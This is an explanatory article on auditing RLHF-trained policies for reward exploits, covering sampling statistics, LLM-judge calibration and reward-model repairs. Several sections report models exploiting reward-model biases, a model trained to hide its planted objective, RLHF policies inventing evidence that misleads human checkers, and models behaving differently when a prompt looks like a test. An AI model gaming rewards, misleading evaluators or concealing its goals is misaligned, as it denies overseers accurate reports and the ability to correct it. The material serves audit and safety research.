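High-scoring answers should contain a surface exploit more often than the average answer does. Suppose 2% of all answers have a fault, and all of those are in the top tenth by reward. Then 20% of the top tenth have the fault, so a team that reads 14 answers from that group has a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Sampling from all answers at random, it would need to read 149 for the same chance. If only half of the faulty answers are in the top tenth, the team needs to read 29 from that group. If the fault is unrelated to the score, sampling from the top tenth doesn't help,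 and the team still needs to read 149.

Score is only one way to choose, and each choice has a weakness.

| Answers to read | What they are likely to contain | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The highest-scoring | Anything the reward model strongly favours | Habits that spread by imitation, without a reward |
| Those that gained most over the reference policy's answer to the same prompt | Whatever training changed to raise the score | Faults that the reference policy already had |
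| The longest | Padding | Missing steps and invented dates |
| Those that the reward model favours and an LLM judge doesn't | Faults that appeal only to the reward model | Inventions that neither can check |

Some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the policy writes. The team should therefore rank each answer against other answers to the same prompt, or the top tenth may be mostly answers to easy questions. If the reward model penalises length, the team should read the shortest answers as well as the longest.

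The team should also sample every setting users can choose, because a fault can be common in one and rare elsewhere. If one ChatGPT response in 1,000 had contained "goblin", about 2.7% of responses under the Nerdy personality would have contained it, because the word was concentrated there. A reader would then have needed 111 Nerdy responses for a 95% chance of seeing the word, instead of 2,995 responses drawn from all of ChatGPT.

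Reasoning is another such setting. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked it questions designed to reveal misaligned behaviour. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. An auditor who reads only answers from the default setting could miss a style habit in the same way, though Kaplan studied safety rather than padding or stock phrases.

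### Why some of the sample must be random

Fourteen clean answers from the top-scoring tenth give no information about the other nine tenths, and the fault may be somewhere the team had no reason to look. For example, a habit that spread to prompts where no reward applied, as "goblin" did, may not raise the score on those prompts, so a sample of top-scoring answers can miss it.

A targeted sample also exaggerates prevalence unless the team corrects for how it chose the answers. Suppose that a team has 10,000 answers. It reads 100 of the 1,000 with the highest scores and finds 20 with boilerplate, then reads 100 of the other 9,000 and finds one. The raw rate is 21 in 200, or 10.5%. But each high-scoring answer had a 1 in 10 chance of selection and represents 10 answers, while each of the others had a 1 in 90 chance and represents 90. Weighting each find by the inverse of its chance of selection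 gives

(20 × 10 + 1 × 90) / 10,000 = 2.9%

The standard error is about 1 percentage point, and most of it comes from the 9,000 lower-scoring answers. Finding one more case among them would raise the estimate to 3.8%, while finding one more among the high-scoring answers would raise it to only 3.0%. So the team can't shrink the random part of the sample much if it wants a precise estimate of prevalence.

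The weights work only if every answer had a known, nonzero chance of selection. An answer that is both long and high-scoring could be drawn from either group, which complicates the calculation. The team can avoid this by assigning each answer to exactly one group before drawing. Answers that a colleague forwarded because they looked odd have no known chance of selection, so the team can use them to write the coding sheet but can't include them in the count.

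*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability. It describes work by other researchers who altered a model's internal activity so that it wrote harmful answers more often, then reweighted those answers to estimate how often the unaltered model would write them. This took far fewer samples than waiting for the failures to occur naturally.

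### Measuring whether a fault has grown

Comparing two checkpoints takes many more readings than finding a fault. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts. When each checkpoint answers different prompts, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed, in a test that looks for both rises and falls. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. A rise from 5% to 10% therefore requires

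(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05² ≈ 430

answers from each checkpoint, although 59 would probably be enough to find the fault at its original rate. At three minutes an answer, 430 answers would take one reader more than 21 hours per checkpoint.

| Change in prevalence | Answers per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 73 |
| 10% to 20% | 197 |
| 14% to 21% | 459 |
| 5% to 10% | 432 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,316 |

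The third row shows the rise in padding that Ines and Tom could not distinguish from chance. A rise is even harder to detect when readers miss faults. If they notice half of them, a rise from 5% to 10% looks like a rise from 2.5% to 5%, and detecting it takes about 900 answers per checkpoint.

Giving both checkpoints the same prompts usually reduces the number of samples needed. Some prompts lead any model to pad its answer, and comparing answers to the same prompt removes that source of variation. If the correlation between the two checkpoints' results is 0.3, the number falls from 430 to about 310. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) found in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that using different inputs for the two systems increased the variance of human comparisons by between 16% and 181% on average in six sets of machine translations.

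When an audit finds no significant rise, the report should state how large a rise it could have missed. With 100 answers per checkpoint and different prompts at each, a fault that starts at 5% has to reach about 17% before the test has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true rate doubled to 10%, the test would probably miss it, and reporting only "no significant change" would be misleading.

Repeated testing creates the opposite problem of false alarms. A team that ran 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing had changed. Kaplan suggests comparing two separate samples from the same model as a check. An auditor could do this by adding a second set of the reference policy's answers to the shuffled pile. If the readers report a large difference between the two sets, the auditor should not trust a similar difference between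 checkpoints.

### Rare words need a program

OpenAI didn't publish how common "goblin" was. If the word appeared in 1 answer in 1,000 before its 175% rise and 2.75 in 1,000 afterwards, a sample of 300 answers would contain an average of 0.3 mentions before the rise and 0.8 after.

| In a sample of 300 answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that no answer has the word | 74% | 44% |
| Chance that exactly one does | 22% | 36% |
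| Chance that two or more do | 4% | 20% |

A reader would most likely find the word "goblin" in neither sample, and finding it once would be no reason to suspect a trend. Detecting the rise reliably would take about 9,600 answers from each model, or 480 hours of reading per model at three minutes an answer. A program could instead search a million answers from each model, and would find the word in about 1,000 from before the rise and 2,750 from after it.

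*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a behaviour is much rarer than 1 in n, the average over n samples is almost always zero, so it can't distinguish one tiny probability from another. An alternative is to use the probabilities that the policy assigns to words, whether or not it writes them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses such probabilities to predict how often queries in deployment will have a substantial chance of producing a behaviour that never appeared in the evaluation. The method could help with a suspected word such as "goblin", but unlike a comparison of all word counts, it requires somebody to name the behaviour first.

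### Several answers to the same prompt

The formulas so far assume that the answers from a checkpoint are independent, but answers to the same prompt tend to share faults. Suppose that a team reads 300 answers, ten to each of 30 prompts. If r is the correlation between answers to the same prompt and m is the number of answers per prompt, the sample is worth about

300 / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent answers. With r at 0.5, that is 55. In the extreme case, where a fault appears in every answer to 5% of prompts and never elsewhere, the 300 answers have only the 79% chance of finding it that 30 answers to different prompts would have.

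Ignoring this makes results look more precise than they are. On DROP, a benchmark that asks several questions about each passage, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the grouping. Kaplan asked each question in six different wordings and counted all six as one independent unit. Kaplan also cites a finding that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can calculate the corrected errors.

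For a fixed amount of reading, sampling one answer to each of many prompts gives the most precise estimate of prevalence. Several answers per prompt are more useful for comparing rewards, as when Ines and Tom's team drew eight for each prompt. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make a policy's answers vary less, because doing so changes the behaviour the team wants to measure.

### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

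An LLM judge can apply the coding sheet to 10,000 answers in the time a person takes to read a few, but its labels may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two kinds of label in a method with roots in survey sampling. For a prevalence, it comes down to

judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate − human rate on the answers that people read)

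Suppose that people and the judge have both coded the same 300 answers for padding.

| | Human: yes | Human: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 33 | 15 | 48 |
| Judge: no | 3 | 249 | 252 |
| Total | 36 | 264 | 300 |

The judge finds padding in 16% of these answers and the people find it in 12%, so the judge's rate is 4 points too high. If it flags 15% of another 10,000 answers, the corrected estimate is 11%, plus or minus 2.8 points (95% interval). The human labels alone would give 12%, plus or minus 3.7 points. To get the narrower interval without the judge, people would have to read about 510 answers instead of 300.

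The correction removes any judge's bias, but a poor judge adds noise. If the judge had wrongly flagged 33 answers and missed 6 of the 36 with padding, the interval would have been plus or minus 4.0 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the judge's labels by a factor chosen from the data. A factor of 0 is the same as ignoring the judge, and a factor of 1 gives the original method. For the judge in the table, the best factor is about 0.66, which narrows the interval to plus or minus 2.4 points.

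The same approach can compare two checkpoints. On each prompt, the team takes the difference between the two answers' human scores and the difference between their machine scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi show that when machine labels are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between these differences. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the reading, and 0.7 saves about half. With one LLM-based metric, 95% confidence intervals calculated from machine scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, while the corrected intervals did so close to 95% of the time. They tested this only on translation, and they warn that the standard significance test can produce too many false positives when there are few human labels.

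An older correction, the Rogan-Gladen formula, uses the judge's error rates directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The judge in the table detects 33 of 36 cases, or 91.7%, and wrongly flags 15 of 264 clean answers, or 5.7%. If it flags 15% of answers, the formula gives a prevalence of 10.8%.

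Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use these error rates to test whether a fault is rare enough for release. Suppose the limit is 5%. If exactly 5% of answers had the fault, the judge would flag about 10%. But the team has only estimated the error rates, so the policy passes only if the judge flags fewer than 7.7% of the 10,000 answers. This threshold keeps the risk of wrongly approving the policy at 5%. Most of the gap between 10% and 7.7% comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, so labelling more clean answers by hand would help more than running the judge on another 10,000. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their test is less powerful than prediction-powered inference, but it shows what kind of errors the judge makes.

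Error rates measured for a judge at one checkpoint may not hold at the next, because reinforcement learning can change the policy's answers in ways that change the judge's errors. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same. Suppose padding rises from 10% to 15% of answers, but the new padding is subtler and the judge's detection rate drops from 91.7% to 50%. The share it flags falls from 14.3% to 12.3%, and the formula with the old error rates gives a prevalence of 7.7%. The team would report that padding had fallen when it had risen by half. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of such reversals and finds that errors from a mismatched calibration grow as the judge gets worse. The safest course is to label a new random sample by hand at each checkpoint that matters.

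These methods help least with rare faults. If 1% of answers are faulty, a random sample of 300 would contain about three faulty ones, too few to estimate how many the judge misses. The team can read extra answers that the judge flagged and weight them by their chance of selection, but the faults that the judge misses are all among the answers it passed.

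## What human readers miss, and how software helps

The main objection to sample audits is that human auditors may share the mistakes the reward model learned from human raters. If raters preferred a confident answer because they couldn't check it, an auditor with equally little time and no sources will probably approve it too. Training may make this worse, because a policy that gets better at scoring well on the reward model may also get better at convincing the auditor.

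### Readers who accepted more wrong answers after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write their own tests and run the program.

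For the passage questions, the team trained one policy on a reward model built for that task and another on a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The readers judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

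Training barely changed how often the answers were right, but the share that readers approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Answers misjudged, before | After | Wrong answers accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
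| Passage questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The error rate rose for at least 71% of readers in each of the three tests, so a few gullible readers cannot explain the increase. The readers did not try less hard, either. The students spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training and wrote slightly more tests for them.

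Human readers can therefore mislead an audit in the same way as an LLM judge whose detection rate drops between checkpoints. In the first row of the table, readers caught 59% of the wrong answers before training and 35% after. If 20% of a policy's answers were wrong at both checkpoints, such readers would flag about 12% of all answers before training and 7% after, ignoring false alarms.

Wen and colleagues also looked at how the answers misled people. The model invented evidence before and after training, but before training, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and some of the arguments switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent. In one about open-access journals, the model invented quotations full of economic statistics, and a reader cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

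The programs changed in a similar way. Faulty programs written after training often passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote, while those written before training typically failed the first. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder for students to check by reading the code.

### A dispute about the training

Critics have since questioned whether ordinary RLHF would produce such answers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of the effect to major bugs in the training code. The reward model scored arguments about a passage without seeing the passage, so it could not reward the truth. During training, the policy saw only the beginning of each passage, which was too little to determine the right answer in nearly nine cases out of ten.

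Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer policy, Llama 3.1, and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. They did not retest the other two setups or repeat the human study. Wen's team replied that it had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate human judges who have no time to check a long source. It added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs.

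The critics have the better case on what ordinary training does. When neither the policy nor the reward model has access to the evidence, the policy has little to learn except how to sound right. But the readers would make the same mistakes whatever produced the answers, and reward models often lack the relevant facts. For example, a reward model that scores an answer about the Marrow Point lighthouse has no document about the museum to compare it with. The experiment is therefore a better guide to questions that the reward model cannot check than to RLHF in general.

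### What time, search and sources change

The readers in the passage task had far too little time. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read, and they had three minutes. Even before the model's RLHF training, they misjudged 43% of answers to two-option questions, where random guessing would misjudge 50%. Three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key, so people could answer the questions reliably when they had time to read.

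More time helps less if readers spend it on the same weak check that the reward used. Students in the pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the reward was based on two simple tests, so training had prepared the policy for this kind of inspection. The full answer key averaged 34 tests per problem. An auditor should include some checks that differ from what the reward measured.

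Searching the passage for the invented quotations about open access would have exposed them in seconds. The trained model also used real quotations out of context, which the search would not catch because the words do appear in the passage.

Each kind of help matters more for some of the three exploits than for others. The entries below are judgements based on how each fault appears in the text, not on tests of readers.

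| | Reading one answer | More time | Searching many answers | Outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Usually visible if the reader tries deleting passages | Helps a hurried reader | Finds long answers, but not useless ones | Rarely matter |
| Boilerplate | Often looks like ordinary politeness | Helps little | Shows the repetition at once | Not needed |
| Confident hallucination | Looks like a correct answer | Helps only if spent on checking | Lists the dates and citations to check | Essential |

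A careful reader might notice most of the padding in a sample but almost none of the invented dates. An audit that reports a single figure for the share of faults that readers catch, covering padding, boilerplate and hallucination together, will mislead.

### Comparing word counts

Software most clearly outperforms a reader at noticing that a phrase has become more common. The team gives two checkpoints the same prompts, so both sets of answers cover the same subjects. A program then counts how many answers in each set contain each word. Counting answers instead of total uses prevents one long story about goblins from inflating the count for "goblin". The program can also count sequences of three to six words this way to detect stock sentences.

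If a word appears in a answers from the earlier checkpoint and b from the later one, and both sets are the same size, a simple test statistic is

z = (b − a) / √(a + b)

For a single word chosen in advance, a value above 2 would rarely occur by chance. But a program that compares 50,000 words could produce up to about 2,500 false alarms at that threshold. Raising the threshold to 4.9 keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5%.

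Suppose again that "goblin" goes from 1 in 1,000 answers to 2.75 in 1,000. With 20,000 answers from each checkpoint, the counts would be about 20 and 55, and z would be 4.0, which is too low to flag the word. With 40,000 answers from each, the counts would be about 40 and 110, and z would be 5.7, so the team would see the word even if no one had suspected it.

Juzek and Ward's comparison of two Llama models used much the same method. A reader still has to decide whether a flagged word is boilerplate. The method also misses padding whose wording varies and invented dates that are all different.

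### Language models as readers

An LLM judge can apply a coding sheet to every answer, but it has its own biases. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo favored bold type, and other judges have accepted stock openers as solutions. If a language model also supplied the comparisons used to train the reward model, the audit may miss the same flaws as the reward model, just as human auditors can share the raters' weaknesses.

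Narrow questions reduce this risk. A judge that might favour bold type when asked "Which answer is better?" has almost no opportunity to do so when asked "Does this answer recommend a film?" Labelling padding is harder because the judge has to decide which text a plausible user would miss if it were cut. Rewording the question won't help a judge recognise an invented date if it can't recall the true one or look it up.

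Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, split each question in two. Their judge, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decided whether a habit could apply to an answer and whether the answer showed it. They then calculated

exploitation rate = answers that show the habit / answers where it could apply

If 2% of all answers are recipes and half of the recipes contain unwanted chocolate, the fault rate is 50% among recipes but only 1% among all answers. An auditor checking for a boilerplate phrase would also want its rate on prompts that don't call for it.

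Before relying on a judge, a team can test it by adding or removing bold type in an answer and checking whether the codes change. It can also require the judge to copy out the passage behind each "yes", and have a program confirm that the passage occurs in the answer. Neither test measures how many faults the judge misses, so people still need to code a random sample.

### Tools that suggest what to look for

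Word counts measure wording, and a coding sheet records faults that somebody has already described. A newer kind of tool looks for patterns of meaning that nobody has named. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to preference data. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a long list of numbers representing a text as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of the features respond to something a person can recognise, such as jokes or refusals.

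The method separates what a dataset can measure from what its raters prefer. For example, a dataset can show how raters feel about doubt only if the two answers in some pairs differ in how much doubt they express. The method can then check whether that difference predicts the winner. Across seven datasets, Movva and colleagues found that a small number of readable features accounted for most of the preferences that could be predicted.

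Movva and colleagues report that Reddit users liked informality and jokes, while annotators in the HH-RLHF and PRISM datasets disliked them. LMArena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples in the LMArena dataset improved safety by 37% with no loss of general performance. So the tool can find a bias before training, when the team can still correct the data.

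An auditor could use the same approach to find which features predict that an answer came from the later of two checkpoints. The tool wasn't built for this task, so the team would first need to test it on a known change.

The feature labels also need checking. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model that scores answers using such features, with labels that GPT-4o writes after reading texts that activate each one. Some of the features associated with human preference are labelled as factual accuracy. A feature with that label might instead respond to confident text with many numbers, and an audit for hallucination has to avoid confusing the two.

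Tools that look inside a reward model can also mislead. Nadaf split the scores of two reward models into contributions from their internal parts, then swapped each part's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer and measured how much the score changed. The parts that appeared to contribute most were not the ones whose swaps changed the score most. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, whereas close agreement would give a value near 1. A team that suspects a phrase of inflating the score should therefore still delete it from the answer and compare the scores.

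### Replaying real conversations

Every tool so far depends on the prompts, and prompts that a developer invents may miss the situations in which a fault occurs. OpenAI has tried to avoid this with Deployment Simulation, which uses people's conversations with its released models to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 Thinking through GPT-5.4, using only those from users who had allowed it and removing identifying details first. It tracked 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, including lying about tools.

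*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares the simulation's estimates with what happened after release. In 8 of the 11 cases where a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's estimate was closer to the true rate than the previous model's rate was. It was also closer than estimates from deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 cases where the researchers could compare the two, though both samples are small. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports more broadly that the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time.

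Real conversations also look less like tests, and a model may behave differently when a prompt looks like one. In the simulation, signs that the model had recognised a test were about as common as in real use, while traditional evaluations produced more of them. OpenAI's results don't cover padding or stock phrases, but the company says the technique could measure any property of a model's answers.

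Users' reactions can also reveal faults that nobody listed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has reasoning models read conversations and use people's responses to find and diagnose misbehaviour. This should work well for faults that annoy people, such as a tone they dislike, but will work less well for a convincing fabrication, such as an invented date, because users who believe it have no reason to object.

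Auditors outside the developer usually don't have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) consider whether public conversations could be used instead.

### Four teams and a planted fault

The most direct test of auditing is to plant a fault and see who finds it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues did this at Anthropic with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They made up 52 reward-model biases, such as scoring recipes higher for including chocolate even when it doesn't suit the dish, and trained the model on invented articles and research papers that described these biases as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model began to exploit the other five as well, without ever being rewarded for it. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

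Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. To succeed, a team had to explain why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, and identify more than 90% of the biases. The hours in the table show how long a team took to discover that the model had learned about the biases, which was the decisive step.

| Team | Access | Route | Hours elapsed | Total researcher hours |
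|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Found a sparse-autoencoder feature for reward-model biases | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Listed odd behaviours, then traced them through such features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but no sparse autoencoders | Got the model to reveal key terms and searched the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find the cause | More than 14 | More than 70 |

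Team 1's researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One of them led the researcher to the invented documents, which were only 1 in 10,000 items in the training data.

Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's reply, ending with words like "I should remember not to mention", and let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an invented Oxford study. Before the team could search for those terms, it found a document by searching for a fictional person's name. This worked because the language model that wrote the documents kept reusing the same few names.

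Team 1 worked quickly with sparse autoencoders, but Marks and colleagues later found that a simpler tool could have done the job. When they searched the training data by meaning, using the same sentence as the query, one of the invented documents ranked 20th. Sparse autoencoders did have an advantage when the search started from an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with chocolate in it. Search by meaning usually failed there, because a recipe has little in common with an article about reward models. The game had only four teams, of different sizes, so its results aren't enough to rank the tools.

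It does show that auditors with the training data can trace a planted fault to its cause in hours. Team 4 did not have the data, so it could not rule out that the developers had trained the model to show each odd behaviour directly. It identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours, despite spending the most time.

Padding, boilerplate and confident hallucination may be easier to see than this fault, because a policy normally isn't trained to hide them, but their cause may be harder to find. The three successful teams found documents that described the biases, whereas no one writes down in advance that a reward model will overvalue a closing summary. The nearest equivalent is the preference data, where the bias is spread over thousands of comparisons.

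### Measuring the habits separately

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it for other researchers to audit. They measured exploitation of ten of the biases by writing 100 prompts for each, all in situations where the bias clearly applied. An LLM judge then decided whether each answer showed the bias. Direct preference optimisation raised the rate of exploitation both for biases it had rewarded and for biases left out of that training.

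Prompts chosen this way reveal habits that a general sample would miss, but only if someone first thinks of the right topic to test. Suppose 1 prompt in 500 asks for a recipe, and the model adds chocolate to half of its recipes. A random sample of 300 answers has only a 26% chance of including a recipe with added chocolate, while 100 recipe prompts would produce about 50.

Auditors can't rely on the model to explain its own habits. In one conversation, it explained photosynthesis, then recommended documentaries and told the user to stay informed about scientific advances. The user asked why those parts felt "tacked on". Before the model was trained in concealment, it correctly blamed the reward model's biases, but afterwards it called the additions valuable suggestions.

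Concealment training also defeated other questioning methods. After the game, Marks and colleagues had the original model complete text about "the assistant" in the third person, and 11.4% of its responses revealed the biases. In the replication, the rate fell to nearly zero. Sheshadri and colleagues did find an internal feature that became active when the model recommended films, wrote needless decimals or inserted the populations of countries. The feature was also active for chemistry and other technical subjects. Since they ran no auditing game, they don't know whether it would have led a team to the cause.

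Planted faults come with an answer key, so the organisers could say that Team 4 had missed more than 85% of them. In an ordinary training run, a team that finds ten faulty habits can't tell whether there were ten or forty. A method from wildlife surveys gives a rough estimate. If one auditor finds eight kinds of fault and another, working separately, finds six, with four in common, the estimated total is

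8 × 6 / 4 = 12

The two auditors have found ten faults between them, so about two remain. The estimate assumes that each auditor is no more likely to find a fault the other found than one the other missed. If both auditors notice the same obvious habits and trust the same confident tone, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Pairing a human reader with a word-count program should give a better estimate than pairing two similar readers, because the human and the program are less likely to miss the same faults.

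## Removing an exploit and checking that no other has replaced it

When an audit traces a fault to the reward model, the team can change the comparisons the reward model learns from, the labels on them, the reward model itself, or the objective the policy maximises. OpenAI could drop the reward that led its model to use creature words because it had designed that reward for one personality. But most biases are part of an otherwise useful reward model, so a repair has to remove the bias and preserve the rest.

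A repair can remove too little of the bias or too much. It can also make a different exploit more rewarding. This last failure is the hardest to notice because the fault everyone was watching goes away.

### Changing the comparisons

The simplest fix is to balance the data so that long answers win no more often than short ones. When Singhal and colleagues did this, it sometimes removed the length bias along with most of what the reward model had learned. Lamparth and colleagues point out that on WebGPT, balancing moved the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance.

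*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) instead adds comparisons to the training data. It aims to remove features that win regardless of the prompt, such as a stock opener, by pairing each prompt with answers borrowed from other prompts. It labels an answer written for the prompt as better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed answers as a tie. Each original pair yields 14 new ones, eight with one borrowed answer and six ties.

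Suppose that a stock phrase appears in 20% of winning answers and 10% of losing ones. When only one answer in a pair has the phrase, that answer wins

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%

of the time. In the eight pairs with one borrowed answer, the phrase is equally common on both sides and predicts nothing. Adding them to the original pair brings the figure down to 52%. Nobody had to name the phrase first, which is the method's main attraction. It has a possible gap, though. A reward model reads the prompt, so it could learn to ignore the phrase when one answer is off topic and still reward it when both are on topic.

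To test the method, Liu and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the winning answers in the training data. They had an ordinary reward model and a repaired one choose among new answers, some with the same opener. The repaired model chose answers with the opener less often. Without the planted phrase, a policy trained on the repaired model's choices reached a length-controlled win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 33.5% for a policy trained on the ordinary model's choices.

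With this method, average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on its reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The method may also remove some of the credit that clear writing deserves, since clear writing improves a response to any prompt.

### Changing the labels

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, look for comparisons that length decided and reverse them. They start from pairs in which the longer answer won. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the answers at other lengths with the same meaning, and a reward model compares the pair again after each rewrite. The flip ratio is

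comparisons in which the preference reverses / all comparisons with rewrites

If it exceeds one half, they treat the pair as biased and correct it by replacing the long answer with its shortened form and marking the other answer as preferred. They also add pairs in which both answers are equally long but one has worse content, so that the reward model can learn from something other than length.

The method flagged 47% of 49,861 pairs. Retraining a 3-billion-parameter policy's reward model on the corrections raised the policy's length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 37.2% and cut the average length of its answers by 45%.

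The reward model's own results are less encouraging. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which users preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, which is about chance. On RewardBench's chat questions, its accuracy fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. Its scores no longer favoured length, but they showed little sign of depending on content. Much of the policy's gain may have come from dropping the padding. No person checked the new labels, so they are only as good as the reward model that produced them.

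### Changing the reward model

ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, or heads. During training,

score = quality head + length head

ODIN trains a reward model with two heads, a length head that follows the answer's length and a quality head that is pushed to be uncorrelated with it. The developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head alone. Liu and colleagues compared ODIN with their own method and measured a length-controlled win rate of 48.3% for ODIN, against 33.5% for the ordinary reward model. Kim and colleagues got only 12.2% from their version, below the 17.0% of the policy before reinforcement learning, though they may not have reproduced the method properly.

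The known drawback of correcting for length is that longer answers are sometimes better. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which both ODIN and balanced data more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer. Bu and colleagues keep the length head and adjust its weight according to the prompt. In a single run, their policy gave shorter answers than the unrepaired policy, winning 37% of comparisons against it and losing 28%.

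Length-bias fitting leaves the reward model alone and corrects its scores. The developers draw a smooth curve through the scores of many answers against their lengths, then compute

repaired score = score − curve at that length

The curve pools answers to different prompts, which can distort the correction. Suppose answers to simple questions average 50 words and score 1, while answers to hard questions average 450 words and score 3. Suppose length makes no difference among answers to the same question. The curve still rises by half a point per 100 words, so the correction takes half a point from an answer that is 100 words longer than its rival, even though the extra length had not raised its score.

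Lamparth and colleagues tested a published version of this method on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts, but it rose slightly among answers to the same prompt, which are the answers selection chooses between. The table compares this method with the last of these repairs, the removal of a bias direction. Correlations are averages over the five reward models, ignoring sign.

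| | No repair | Length curve | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation within a prompt, AlpacaEval | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correlation within a prompt, GSM8K | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy of the best of 64 answers, GSM8K | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

For one reward model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, the length curve lowered the GSM8K accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The direction removal is the method that Fein and colleagues also used for hedging. Just before a reward model computes its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The team collects these lists for pairs of answers that differ in one feature, such as a concise and a verbose solution to the same problem. Subtracting the average list without the feature from the average list with it, and scaling the result to length 1, gives the direction p. The repair is

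h − alpha × (p · h) × p

where p · h measures how far the answer points in that direction. With alpha at 1, none of that component reaches the score. The method needs few examples and no retraining. In the AlpacaEval test, 293 prompts were enough to find the direction.

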